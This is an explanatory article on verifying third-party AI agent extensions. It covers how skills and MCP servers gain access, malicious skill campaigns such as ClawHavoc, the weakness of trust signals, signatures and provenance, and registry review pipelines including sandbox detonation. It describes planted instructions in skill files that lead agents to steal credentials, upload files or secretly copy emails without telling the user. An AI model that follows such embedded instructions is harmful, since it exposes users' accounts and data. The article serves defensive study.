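# Verifying third-party extensions for AI agents: what trust, review and monitoring can establish

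## What an agent extension is and what installing one hands over

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks, for example by reading files, running commands or sending messages. The host is the program that runs the agent and controls which tools, files and accounts it can reach. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, is a host, as is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. Both accept extensions, which are third-party add-ons that give an agent new instructions, code or tools. People find extensions in registries, which are public catalogues that often let them install one with a single command.

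The main kinds of extension are only a few years old, and the later ones require more trust than the first. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces them back to ChatGPT plugins (2023–2024). A plugin ran on its maker's servers, could perform only the operations listed in its manifest, and had to pass a review before it appeared in the store. OpenAI shut plugins down in April 2024. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to communicate with outside tools, followed that November. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. It may run on the user's own machine with the user's permissions, and the protocol requires no review. In October 2025 Anthropic introduced skills. A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which contains instructions in ordinary prose; scripts and reference files are optional. Writing a skill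 takes no programming, and several dozen agent products now support the format.

### One skill from listing to use

Li and colleagues give a harmless example of a skill, called pdf-processing. If its author published it on ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, the listing would show its description and the latest results of OpenClaw's automated security scans. The install command would put the skill into a folder named "skills" in the agent's workspace, and the host would pick it up in the next session.

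Loading then takes three steps. At the start of a session, the host puts the name and description of every installed skill in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. For this skill, the description is a line or two explaining that it extracts text and tables from PDF files and that the agent should use it when the user mentions PDFs. When the user asks for a table from a report, the model compares the request with that description, judges the skill relevant and reads the rest of SKILL.md into its context window (the text it can use while working). Because the author wrote the description, the author has a lot of influence over when the skill is used.

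The instructions direct the agent to run a bundled script, extract.py, on the file, to run a second script if the user wants PDFs merged, and to download any PDF that is on the web. The agent runs extract.py as a command. Li and colleagues point out that the script's source code never enters the context window, so the model receives only the output. If the script's author had added a few lines to copy the user's passwords elsewhere, the extracted table could look exactly the same.

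On a personal computer without a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running programs), the script has the user's access, so it can open any file the user can, including files unrelated to PDFs.

### Code and instructions

The skill acts through both code and prose. The code, extract.py, runs like any other program. It is less obvious how the prose in SKILL.md can do anything.

A skill without a single script can lead an agent to delete a folder or post a private file to a website, because the agent already has the tools for both. The host gives the model some text, the model produces a request such as "run this command", and the host runs the command and returns the result to the model as more text. Anyone who writes part of the text the model receives therefore has some influence over which commands the host runs. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, a study of ClawHub, describe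 skills in general as carrying little or no executable code while still producing real side effects inside a trusted host.

A host cannot easily filter out harmful instructions because it cannot reliably tell instructions from information. Li and colleagues compare this with databases, where programmers solved a similar problem by sending the query and the user's values separately, so that a value can never become a command. Skills have no such separation. The skill author's instructions and the contents of a PDF downloaded during a task both reach the model as text, so a sentence in the PDF can also act as an instruction.

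This makes the prose harder to check than the code. A reviewer can read extract.py and, with effort, work out what it will do on a given input. The effect of SKILL.md also depends on the model that reads it and on what the user asks. Li and colleagues note that models differ in how they respond to identical attacks carried in skills. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) accordingly rates a skill as only partly verifiable before use, and a tool with a fixed schema as verifiable. MCP servers fall in between. The model calls their tools with defined parameters, which limits what a call can contain, but the server behind the tool still runs someone else's code.

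### What a skill declares, what the host permits, what happens

Xiong and Zhang distinguish three layers: the contents a skill declares, the host's policy on which tools are visible and where they may run, and an actual run and its effects. Evidence about one layer establishes little about the other two.

Li and colleagues use set notation to describe the gap between what a skill declares and what it can do. *A* is the set of all actions available to the agent, and *D* is the set of actions that the skill declares in its description and in the optional fields of its header. A user who installs the skill has approved roughly *D*, plus whatever else they read, but the skill receives all of *A*. The user therefore hands over the actions in *A* minus *D* without having been told about them.

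For pdf-processing, *D* is the extraction of text and tables. Merging files and downloading them from the web appear only in the body of the instructions, so even this benign skill does things its description omits. *A* is far larger. Depending on the host, it may include reading stored passwords, sending email from a connected account, or rewriting the standing instructions that the agent loads in later sessions. The approval carries over to every later session and covers irreversible actions as well as reversible ones. It attaches to the skill's identity rather than its content, so if the author rewrites SKILL.md next month, the user's approval of the old text also covers the new text.

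Formal declarations do little to narrow the gap, because skill authors rarely make them. Xiong and Zhang ran a detector for twelve kinds of privileged capability, such as shell commands, network access and credentials, over the 64,324 ClawHub skills whose text it could read. It found signs of at least one in 85.06% of them. Only 450 of its 153,986 matches came from header fields in which an author can declare a capability, and the rest came from patterns in the text, so a user who read only the header fields would have seen almost none of these signs. The detector is coarse (it looks for such things as web addresses and words about credentials), and a match does not show that a skill ever uses the capability.

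The second layer belongs to the host, and hosts differ. According to Li and colleagues, the same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox on the Claude API, Anthropic's service for developers, but with the user's full local rights under Claude Code, unless the user turns on the isolation modes that Claude Code now offers. The header field "allowed-tools" names the tools that a skill may use. Claude Code applies this field when authorising tool use, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, does not read it, so the skill gets whatever tools the developer's application grants. Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*, a registry separate from ClawHub, lists more than a dozen hosts for its skills. A registry's check of a skill's text cannot establish which of these policies will apply when the skill runs.

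A sandbox does not fully solve the problem either. Li and colleagues observe that nobody can tell whether a sandbox is adequate when the skill never had to state what it needs. If pdf-processing asks for network access, the request could be part of an attack or a way to fetch a PDF from a website. Only the third layer, the run itself, would show which, and by then the skill has already acted.

### ClawHavoc

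The best-known case of malicious skills dates from February 2026. Koi, a security company that sells defences against this kind of attack, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and reported 341 as malicious. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) describes skills that posed as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers, finance tools and automatic updaters. Some had names one typo away from "clawhub".

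Each skill came with professional-looking documentation, including a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install a helper program first. Windows users got a link to a password-protected archive, and Mac users got a command to paste into the terminal. Both led to malware stored elsewhere. The Mac malware was a version of Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to collect passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys developers use to log in to servers. Antivirus software could not scan the contents of the locked archive. A malware scan of the skill's own files would have found no malicious program, because the package contained only directions to one.

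The six remaining skills used other methods, and three of them carried the attack in their code. Two offered a working search of the betting site Polymarket, but one line deep inside the search function gave an outsider control of the machine whenever somebody used the skill as intended. A reviewer who looked only at the installation steps would have missed it. The third posed as a weather tool, read the host's credentials file and sent the contents away. None of the three needed to break into OpenClaw, because the host's ordinary permissions were enough.

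These figures come from Koi, a vendor that promotes its own scanner in the same post. Koi published the names of all 341 skills, so others can check the list, and The Hacker News reported that a second group, OpenSourceMalware, had flagged the same campaign. Koi's breakdown by category is less exact, because its numbers add up to 345. The 341 skills were 12% of the 2,857 listings, but that share doesn't measure how many people installed one, and Koi gives no count of victims. By 16 February, Koi had raised its total to 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, so the number had more than doubled while the share had fallen below 8%.

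According to The Hacker News, anyone could upload a skill to ClawHub if they had an account at least one week old on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, then added a reporting feature that hides a skill by default once more than three users have reported it. OpenClaw has since banned disguised install commands and installers that download and run code nobody can readily review, and it now keeps new plugin releases out of public installation until automated checks finish. Even so, Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, found five unblocked malicious skills between February and May 2026. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* still describes ClawHub as open to publishing and states that ClawHub does not maintain or patch other people's code. OpenClaw advises users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them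 before enabling them.

### The size of the task

Reading every extension in a large registry would be difficult because there are so many. Xiong and Zhang counted 33,399 listings on ClawHub in March 2026 and 65,175 in June, 91 days later. The March figure was reconstructed from records that only partly survive, and the increase is net, since about 2,400 of the March listings were no longer visible by June. New listings peaked in March and were at a fraction of that level in May. On 14 July the registry held 68,096 listings.

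The net increase averaged about 350 skills a day over the 91 days. Reading each one for ten minutes would take 58 hours a day, or seven people working full time, and ten minutes is not long to find one hostile line among hundreds. A registry could perhaps hire seven people, but a single user cannot read at that rate. Other users offer little help, since 77.86% of the June listings had neither a star nor a comment.

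So most people who install a skill will rely on a check that somebody else made. If pdf-processing is called "safe", for example, someone may have read extract.py and found that it opens no network connection. That finding is useful, but it covers only the script, not the skill's prose, and it is only as reliable as the reviewer's word or the evidence the reviewer left behind. It also applies only to the copy the reviewer read, so if the author uploads a new one, the finding may no longer apply to what the agent runs. For any badge, scan or review, users therefore need to know which property it establishes, of which version, on whose evidence, and for how long.

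## Telling implicit trust from verified trust on a listing

Most of the reassuring details on an extension's listing are not evidence of what the extension does. Implicit trust means relying on an extension without evidence for the specific property that matters. Verified trust means relying on a stated property of a stated version, with evidence that someone else can check.

Suppose two people install pdf-processing. One trusts it because the listing shows 400 stars and a familiar-looking publisher. The other trusts it because a named reviewer read one exact version of extract.py, reported that it opens no network connection, and published notes that anyone can compare with the file. The second person has verified trust, but only in that one property of that version. Both are guessing about everything else, including the prose in SKILL.md.

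### The publisher's name and account

The publisher's name shows which account uploaded an extension. Users tend to assume it belongs to a person or company they have heard of. Xiong and Zhang found owner details on 99.82% of the 65,175 ClawHub listings in their June 2026 snapshot. Because almost every listing has this field, it does little to separate good listings from bad ones, and it doesn't tie the account to a real person.

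FakeGit, a malware campaign on GitHub that peaked in April 2026, relied partly on misleading names. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026), the security vendor Island counted about 7,600 malicious repositories, more than 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers. One account's name differed from a known developer's by one character, and its owner closely copied that developer's profile before publishing a malicious MCP server. Island tied the repositories to about 6,600 accounts, little more than one repository per account, so an operator loses almost nothing when GitHub closes an account.

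An account's age shows only when it was created, but users read it as a track record. ClawHub required accounts to be at least a week old, which an attacker running a months-long campaign could easily wait out. Snyk, another security vendor, noted that the registry did not also require code signing or a security review.

Old accounts carry a different risk, because their owners can lose control of them. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* describes TrojanPony, a campaign that spread a password stealer through copies of well-known skills. The information comes from AIR, a security company that sells its own marketplace for agent add-ons. AIR counted 487 infected public repositories on 26 November, and twenty of them belonged to a legitimate developer whose access token had been stolen. A user who checked the publisher of those twenty would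 have found a real developer with a history.

### Stars, comments and downloads

A star records that an account clicked a button, but users read it as approval from someone who tried the extension or even inspected it. One FakeGit repository copied the name and layout of a project with over 67,000 stars and collected 63 stars and 18 forks (copies under other accounts), enough to look established at a glance. Stars may also belong to a whole collection rather than to one skill. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that AIR sought credibility for a harmless test skill by submitting it to a repository with around 36,000 stars.

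Asking an agent to search for an extension does not add an independent check. In Island's tests, Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all returned FakeGit repositories without anyone giving them a link. When asked for a free Walmart MCP server, Gemini and ChatGPT both listed the same malicious repository first. When asked for a free "cinematic prompt" skill, Claude Code recommended a legitimate one but included a malicious repository's installation steps in the same answer. In other runs, it inspected that repository more closely and refused to recommend it.

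A download count records how many times a file was fetched. It does not show who or what fetched it, how many people kept the extension, or whether any of them inspected its contents. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that Zenity Labs counted 1.7 million installs for one family of malicious skills, but said this figure was aggregate downloads, not unique victims. On ClawHub, the median listing had 515 downloads in June, while the top tenth of listings had 46.93% of all downloads.

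Xiong and Zhang of Monash University tested whether such signals hold steady over time. They compared skills that stayed on ClawHub with skills that disappeared, using seven simple features. The features were downloads, whether the skill had any stars, whether it had more than one version, the number of versions, the number of files, whether it contained scripts, and the number of scripts. Their measure runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship and a positive value means the skills that stayed tended to score higher on that feature.

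The value for downloads was −0.19 in the March data and +0.20 for the full June population, which the researchers followed until July. It was −0.35 among the 31,031 June listings that already existed in March, so the older skills that disappeared tended to have more downloads than those that stayed. Age partly explains the difference, since the June population mixed old skills with tens of thousands of new ones. The other features did no better, as all seven turned negative in the older group and none passed the full set of stability checks.

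This result measures continued listing, not safety. A skill can disappear because its author withdrew it or because ClawHub removed it, and 97.54% of the June listings were still there in July, so the comparison rests on a small number of disappearances. The result gives no reason to think that popular skills are dangerous, but it is a reason to distrust any fixed score built from these counts, because a rule that fitted the March data would have had the association with downloads backwards by June. Xiong and Zhang also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Someone who publishes a malicious skill has an obvious motive to inflate its stars and downloads.

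More than three quarters of the June listings had no stars or comments, and only 1.72% had a comment. ClawHub had also stopped showing the text of comments, so the researchers could retrieve only the number of comments on each listing.

Signs of privileged capabilities were about as common among these neglected skills (84.34%, or 42,160 skills) as among all readable skills (85.06%). Across the registry, the most common signs were of shell commands (58.08%) and network access (57.06%). Skills with a comment showed signs of slightly more capabilities on average (2.92 against 2.32). Tens of thousands of skills therefore appear to call for powerful access and show no sign that anyone but the author has examined them.

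### The source link and a change of owner

Many listings link to a source repository, and some registries store only the link, not a copy of the extension. The link shows where the code is now, but users infer that whoever earned the extension its reputation still controls that address.

GitHub addresses contain the owner's username, which can change hands. Global Security Mag's *Millions of GitHub Users and Thousands of Repositories at Risk* (2023), a news item supplied by the security company Checkmarx, quotes GitHub's documentation as saying that after a change of username, "your old username becomes available for anyone else to claim." Whoever claims it can create a repository at the old address. CraftedSignal's *Agent Skill Marketplace Supply Chain Attack via GitHub Account Hijacking* (2026) identifies this weakness in marketplaces that index skills by their GitHub address, where a listing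 still points to the old username after someone else claims it.

GitHub protects some addresses by retiring the names of repositories that people copied more than 100 times in the week before the owner's account changed its name or closed. This protects popular projects, but a skill with a few hundred users might never be copied that often in a week.

AIR claims that takeovers of this general type have happened at scale. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* summarised its earlier research, which it called SkillJacking. It reported that 925 skills already in use "were hijacked out from under their maintainers" through control of the repositories behind them, and that 134,000 agents were affected. That averages about 145 agents per skill, which would mean most of the skills were used by fairly few agents.

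AIR reported these figures itself, so they deserve caution. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* attributes them to AIR but does not independently confirm them. The two accounts also leave it unclear whether criminals took over the 925 skills or AIR's researchers did so as a demonstration. AIR sells a product that promises protection from such attacks, and for that reason The Hacker News (2026) had already advised readers to be sceptical of the company's numbers for its earlier test skill.

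Regardless of AIR's totals, a listing can keep the publisher's name, the account's apparent standing, the stars and the downloads after a takeover. These may all be accurate records of what the previous owner did, but a user who relies on them is trusting someone who no longer controls the extension.

### What signatures and provenance records establish

Signatures address part of this problem. They use a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. Changing one character of the file produces a different hash, and with a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The publisher also has a pair of keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anyone may have. Signing and checking then take three steps.

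1. The publisher computes the hash of the package, *h* = *H*(package).
2. The publisher combines *h* with the private key to produce a signature, *s*, and releases *s* with the package.
3. The user computes the hash of the copy that arrived and uses the public key to check that *s* matches it.

If the signature check succeeds, someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. The check fails if anyone altered the package after signing. The user still needs a reliable way to know whose public key it is, because an impostor can also generate a key pair.

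Signature verification doesn't examine what a package does. If pdf-processing's author signed a version that stole passwords, the check would correctly succeed, because the package came from that author and had not changed since it was signed.

A signature also covers only what its owner signed. TrojanPony's infected skills launched a genuine, signed updater for the text editor Notepad++. The attackers had placed a tampered library file next to it, and Windows loaded that file along with the updater. Someone who checked only the updater's signature would have found it valid.

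A provenance record, or attestation, is a signed statement of where and how a package was built. npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, offers an example in its Trusted Publishing feature. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A package's maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository, and which workflow file in it, may publish the package. A workflow file is a script that GitHub runs automatically, for instance to build a release.
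2. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues it a signed identity token.
3. npm checks the token against the maintainer's settings and exchanges it for a permission to publish that expires within minutes.
4. The release carries a signed build record that names the repository it came from.

This improves on the older practice, in which maintainers kept long-lived publishing tokens that a thief could use for months. A user can also trace the release to a repository and read the source there.

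But researchers at Bloom Security found that npm identified the repository by its name. GitHub also gives every repository and owner a permanent number that stays the same if the name changes. It includes both numbers in the token, but npm did not check them. A stranger who took over a repository name that the maintainer had abandoned but npm still trusted could publish new versions of the package. Each release would carry a valid build record naming the stranger's repository, which had the old name, so a user who compared names would see nothing wrong.

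Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with a combined total of over a million downloads a month. It tested the attack only on its own package and repositories, and nobody knows whether anyone has used the flaw in a real attack. GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October 2026. A new configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes with it, and the first successful release binds it to the repository's permanent identity. It is unclear from GitHub's statement whether GitHub also bound configurations that maintainers had used before the change.

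The flaw affects agent users because agents install packages too. Bloom estimates from its own monitoring data that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's, usually without any review of the package or its maintainer.

Better identity checks can fix the flaw in npm, but a record of where a release came from still doesn't show that the release behaves well. Xiong and Zhang place signed provenance among several records that certify something narrow, none of which certifies safety or observed behaviour. Signed provenance is most useful after a release turns out to be malicious, because a reliable record shows which repository the release came from and which other releases need checking.

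### Five claims inside "this extension is safe"

Someone who calls an extension safe may mean at least five things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Who can attest it | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular person or organisation published it | A signature or publishing record tied to a permanent account number or key, and a reliable link from that account to the person | The registry or code host for the account; the publisher, through a channel of their own, for the link | When the account, repository or key changes hands, or someone steals it |
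| Its bytes are unchanged | A hash of the whole package that matches the hash of a reference copy | Anyone who has both the package and the reference hash | When a new version arrives; it never covers files that the extension downloads later |
| It contains no known malware | A scan of every file in a stated version, with the scanner's name, version and date | Whoever ran the scan; others can repeat it | When the package changes or researchers identify new malware |
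| It does what it says and nothing else | A reading of the code and the instructions, with test runs on a stated model and host | A reviewer who publishes what they read, ran and found | When the extension, the model, the host or an outside service it uses changes |
| It can reach only certain things | The host's actual restrictions, and a test in which a forbidden action fails | Whoever runs the host | When the settings, the host's software or the connected accounts change |

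An extension can satisfy some of these claims and fail others. The ClawHavoc skills that sent users to outside malware could have had matching hashes and passed a malware scan of their own files, but they did not do what their descriptions claimed. A skill from a stranger with no reputation may still satisfy the last claim if the host runs it in a sandbox with no access to the network or private files.

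The claim about behaviour is the hardest to establish, because test runs cover only the requests the tester thought of and the models the tester used. A reviewer can report that they found nothing else the skill does, but this doesn't show that there is nothing else.

The claim about reach is easier to test, but a listing is not enough to verify it. Li and colleagues point out that the skills specification does not enforce the capabilities a skill declares.

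Evidence about one component also does not cover the components it calls. Red Hat (2026) describes trust in Claude Code plugins as transitive: a skill invokes a command, the command calls a script, and the script reaches an MCP server. The user consented only to the install, not to each of these individually. A reviewer who reads only the skill has not checked the MCP server.

### What a "verified" badge means

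A badge shows that some check had a positive result. Users tend to read it as covering all five claims, but the check may have been only an email confirmation or a single scan.

On ClawHub, 99.51% of the June listings carried at least one automated review status. Xiong and Zhang treat this figure as a measure of coverage, not as evidence that the reviews were correct, independent or done by humans. A status shows that the registry has a result on file, but the user still has to find out what produced it. When AIR investigated one TrojanPony skill, it was still listed in a public skill directory with a "pass" from each of three automated security services, none of which had established that the skill was harmless.

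A directory listing has meant different things on different platforms. A listing in OpenAI's former plugin store was evidence that the plugin had passed automated and human checks. MCP has no such checkpoint, and Li and colleagues report that the major community marketplaces for skills don't require a review either. Anthropic advises users to "only install Skills from trusted sources", but leaves them to decide which sources those are.

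A registry listing can make an extension look trustworthy even if the registry never examined it. Island found more than 600 listings for FakeGit repositories on public AI registries, including LobeHub, Glama, MCP.so and MCP Market. Some of these registries automatically copied the repository's documentation, including the malicious download link. A user who found the same extension in two registries might count that as two endorsements, although both pages copied the attacker's text.

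Xiong and Zhang suggest that registries show the version reviewed, the evidence used, the review's type and date, and whether the displayed status came from a metadata check, an automated scan or a human inspection. They also want registries to show "unknown" as a result, so that a skill whose files a scanner could not read doesn't look clean. With those details, a badge would support verified trust in whatever property the review examined. Without them, it is sensible to read "verified" in the weakest sense that fits, usually that an account exists or a scan ran.

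### The case for implicit trust

People often install software on implicit trust, usually without harm. This is reasonable because checking takes time, most extensions are harmless, and a publisher with a reputation to lose has a reason to behave well.

Skipping a review makes sense, roughly, when its cost *c* is greater than *p* × *d* × *L*, where *p* is the share of extensions that are malicious, *d* is the share of malicious ones that the review would catch, and *L* is the loss from installing a malicious one. If a ten-minute review costs $10 of somebody's time and we generously assume that it catches everything, so that *d* is 1, skipping it makes sense when *L* is below $10 divided by *p*.

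The answer depends heavily on *p*. *Locate-and-Judge* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that University of Luxembourg researchers confirmed 131 malicious skills among 134,934 from three marketplaces, or about one in a thousand. At that rate, skipping the review makes sense for any loss below roughly $10,300. In Koi's first audit of ClawHub, 12% of listings were malicious, which lowers the threshold to about $84. The Luxembourg figure is a minimum because it counts only the skills that the researchers' method found and confirmed. Koi's figure comes from one registry during an attack. Both are shares of listings, so the risk per installation could be higher or lower.

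The evidence supports the premise that most extensions are harmless. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe a scan of 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files at the firm Workloft. They read all 276 serious warnings by hand and found nothing malicious. The sample is small and self-reported, and 30 of the skills were the firm's own. Extensions written without harmful intent can also be insecure. Li and colleagues cite a scan of 42,447 skills in which 26.1% had at least one security vulnerability.

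But the loss can be large even when the risk is small. On a host without a sandbox, one bad skill may reach every password and account the user has. Someone who tries a skill on an empty machine with no accounts has little to lose and can reasonably skip the review. On a work laptop with access to company systems, the potential loss could easily exceed the $10,300 threshold.

Reputation is the weakest part of the case. It deters publishers from cheating when a new identity is hard to get, because a publisher who is caught then loses something they can't quickly replace. An established company that publishes extensions under its own name meets this condition fairly well, since a malicious release would damage the rest of its business. A publisher who can get a new account by waiting a week does not meet it. Even a reputation that is hard to replace deters only its owner, not a thief who publishes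 with the owner's access token.

Reputation also reflects harm only when victims notice it and trace it to the extension. Users soon complain about a skill that produces broken tables, but one that produces good tables while copying passwords may get no complaints. A victim who finds a drained account weeks later has little reason to connect it with a PDF tool. TrojanPony's copies mostly did what users expected. On a registry where fewer than 2% of listings have a comment, a lack of complaints is very weak evidence that a skill has harmed no one.

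The cost of checking is the condition that registries and reviewers can do most to change, because one review can serve everyone who installs the same version. A $10 review costs about two cents a download when spread over 515 downloads, the median on ClawHub. Even at the Luxembourg rate of one malicious skill in a thousand, a perfect review at that price would be worth having if the expected loss from a malicious skill were above about $20. The saving depends on the reviewer publishing enough for later users to check which version the reviewer read and what they found. Otherwise, later users must repeat the work or take the reviewer's word for it.

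## Reviewing an extension before it is listed

A registry can do this shared review before it lists an extension. A thorough review starts with the methods that take the fewest resources and ends with those that take the most: fixed rules applied to the files, a language model's reading of the instructions, a trial run on an isolated machine, and human judgement. Few skill registries go that far. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a collection of malicious skills for testing detectors, describes public skill platforms as doing only light moderation and leaving detection to outside tools.

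### The stages of a review

Fixed rules search files for known strings and patterns, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it immediately, or a reference to the folder where a computer keeps its login keys. They are fast, give the same answer every time, and work best against attackers who repeat themselves. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced 85 malicious skills to one publisher and found the same 26 lines in all of them, so a single rule could have caught them all.

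A rule match does not show why a pattern is there. A command that deletes files may be sabotage or routine cleanup of a temporary folder, and a skill that reads an access key may need it to log in to the service it was written for. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of what skills can do, therefore separates capability from evidence of malicious intent. Rules also miss whatever their writers did not anticipate, and disguised skills often pass scanners that only examine files.

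A language model can read SKILL.md for its meaning, which matters because an attack may need no code. One skill in Liu and colleagues' collection contained an instruction to send a hidden copy of group emails to an outside address without telling the user. A malware scanner would have had no code to examine, but anyone who understood the instruction would have seen the problem. Of the 632 vulnerabilities the researchers labelled in malicious skills, 84.2% were in SKILL.md files and 8.5% in executable code.

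A model's review of a skill is a judgement about the skill's text, so it doesn't show what an outside server will send back when the skill contacts it. The skill's author writes that text and can word it to influence the verdict.

In a trial run, reviewers install the skill on an isolated machine stocked with decoy passwords and keys that unlock nothing. They record which files the skill opens, which commands it runs and which addresses it contacts. If the skill sends a decoy key to an unknown server, the reviewers have strong evidence of theft, even if its files looked harmless. A run with no suspicious activity shows only how the skill behaved that time.

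Human reviewers can compare this evidence with the skill's purpose. Liu and colleagues found a near-exact copy of a legitimate presentation skill, with three lines added to the original 484. The new lines were instructions to run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files to an outside server. A reviewer with both copies would quickly notice the difference, but a reviewer with only the altered copy would have to question why a presentation tool makes backups, and might not do so when tired.

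Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) measured how much each automated stage adds to the others in *The Devil Wears Markdown*. They gave the same model-based reasoning system different evidence about 140 skills, 80 malicious and 60 labelled harmless.

| Evidence given to the system | Malicious skills missed (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's contents | 26 | 21 |
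| Contents and rule findings | 52 | 3 |
| Contents and trial-run records | 17 | 5 |
| Contents, rule findings and trial-run records | 12 | 5 |

The trial run helped most. With rule findings alone, the system flagged fewer harmless skills but missed twice as many malicious ones. The sample is small, each skill had only one trial run, and the malicious skills were not designed to evade this system.

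One of the five false alarms was a skill called research-lookup. It used a vendor's documented installation command and sent a service's access key to that same service. The system's report described the command as ordinary setup, and the trial-run score was below the threshold for malware, but the final verdict was still "malware", with a score of 92 out of 100. Truong-Le and colleagues designed the system to pass a case to a person if it remained unresolved after three rounds of reasoning. None of the 140 cases did, so no person reviewed research-lookup. A registry that sends only unresolved cases to a person will not catch mistakes in the cases its software resolves.

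### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu and colleagues used all four methods on a much larger scale. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two community registries that index skills hosted on GitHub. They then narrowed the set in three steps.

1. They searched the scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read the instructions for attempts to override the user or hide directions. This left 4,287 candidates, or 4.4% of the skills.
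2. They ran every candidate in isolation. Of these, 762 showed at least one sign of harmful behaviour.
3. Two of the researchers examined the 762 by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious.

The trial runs took place in Docker containers, isolated environments that share one computer's operating system. Each container ran Ubuntu Linux with 2 GB of memory and held fake service keys and login keys. Tools in it recorded network traffic, file changes and requests to the operating system. The researchers started each skill through its documented entry points and with inputs that GPT-5.2 wrote from the skill's description. They ran it three to five times with varied inputs, under a 60-second limit. A skill went on to human review if it sent a fake key to an outside address, contacted an undocumented outside address, unpacked hidden code or unexpectedly sought administrator rights.

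The two reviewers separately read the logs and code for each of the 762 skills, compared the documentation with what the skill had done, and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. They called a skill malicious only if both reached that verdict with a confidence of at least 2 ("probable"). They report 94.5% agreement and nine disagreements, which is consistent only if the agreement rate covers about 165 skills rather than all 762. Most of the 605 skills they did not confirm as malicious were harmless tools with security functions, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences.

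The 157 confirmed malicious skills are 0.16% of the collection. This is a lower bound, mainly because 94,093 skills matched none of the 14 patterns used in the first step. The researchers therefore did not run those skills in a container, apart from a sample of 150 that they later used as harmless examples.

The 60-second limit hid other malicious skills. A skill might wait for a certain date, act only on a company's production server, or store something in one session and use it in the next. Some malicious programs check for signs of a test container and do nothing harmful if they find them. The total could also omit a skill that only one of the two reviewers thought was malicious.

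It is much less clear how far the true number exceeds 157. Liu and colleagues examined 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and classified 93.2% as containing dormant triggers that the trial had not set off. If that share held for all 4,130, about 3,850 skills would contain such triggers, nearly 25 times the confirmed number. They call these skills "dormant malware" in an appendix, but nobody had seen them do any harm.

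The sample is also hard to reconcile with the other results. If most of the 605 unconfirmed skills from the human review were harmless, they alone would make up more than 7% of the 4,130, yet the researchers classed only 4.9% of the sample as legitimate tools. It therefore seems safer to treat 157 as a minimum and 3,850 as a rough estimate of how many skills are worth another look.

The registries eventually removed or de-indexed all 157 skills. Liu and colleagues treat this as independent confirmation because registry operators have their own records of users and authors. The removals are supporting evidence, but an operator who receives a detailed malware report has good reason to delete the skill without repeating the investigation.

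### SkillDetonate

A better trial run can catch some of what the 60-second containers missed. *Cloak and Detonate* (2026) presents SkillDetonate, a sandbox for testing a skill before installation. Its makers work at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*.

SkillDetonate has an agent use the skill and bases its verdict on what reaches the operating system, not on the agent's opinion of the skill. It works as follows:

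1. When the skill or the agent opens a sensitive file, such as a login key, SkillDetonate supplies a unique marker in place of the real contents.
2. It tracks the marker through every program and file that handles it, including programs that compress or encrypt the data.
3. If the skill writes new instructions for itself during the run, SkillDetonate gives them to the agent too, so that they are also tested.
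4. It reports the skill as malicious if marked data goes to an outside address that is not on an approved list. It also does so if the skill writes outside its permitted folders or runs a program from an untrusted source.

Tracking the marker matters because many harmless skills read a private file or use the network. When the researchers removed the tracking and judged skills on those actions alone, false alarms rose from 2% to 16%, while detection barely changed.

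SkillDetonate detected 96.7% of synthetic attacks, or 94.8% when the researchers added attacks disguised by another team's method. It detected 87.3% of 622 real malicious skills and their disguised versions. It also raised false alarms on three of 150 harmless test cases, a rate of 2%. All 150 came from the synthetic collection, so the rate could differ for ordinary skills on a registry.

The real-world detection rate depends on which attacks the researchers could test. They started with 703 malicious skills and left out 81 whose effects they couldn't reproduce on a single Linux machine. If SkillDetonate had missed all 81, its detection rate would have been about 77%. They also left out synthetic attacks that work by persuading the user, as the ClawHavoc skills did. A Linux sandbox also could not have run ClawHavoc's Windows and Mac malware.

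Most of the misses among real skills occurred because the agent read the malicious instruction but did not carry it out, so there was no harmful action to record. In other cases, the attack needed a server that had since gone offline or an account that the sandbox lacked. A few skills ran past the 900-second time limit, which was fifteen times the limit in Liu and colleagues' study.

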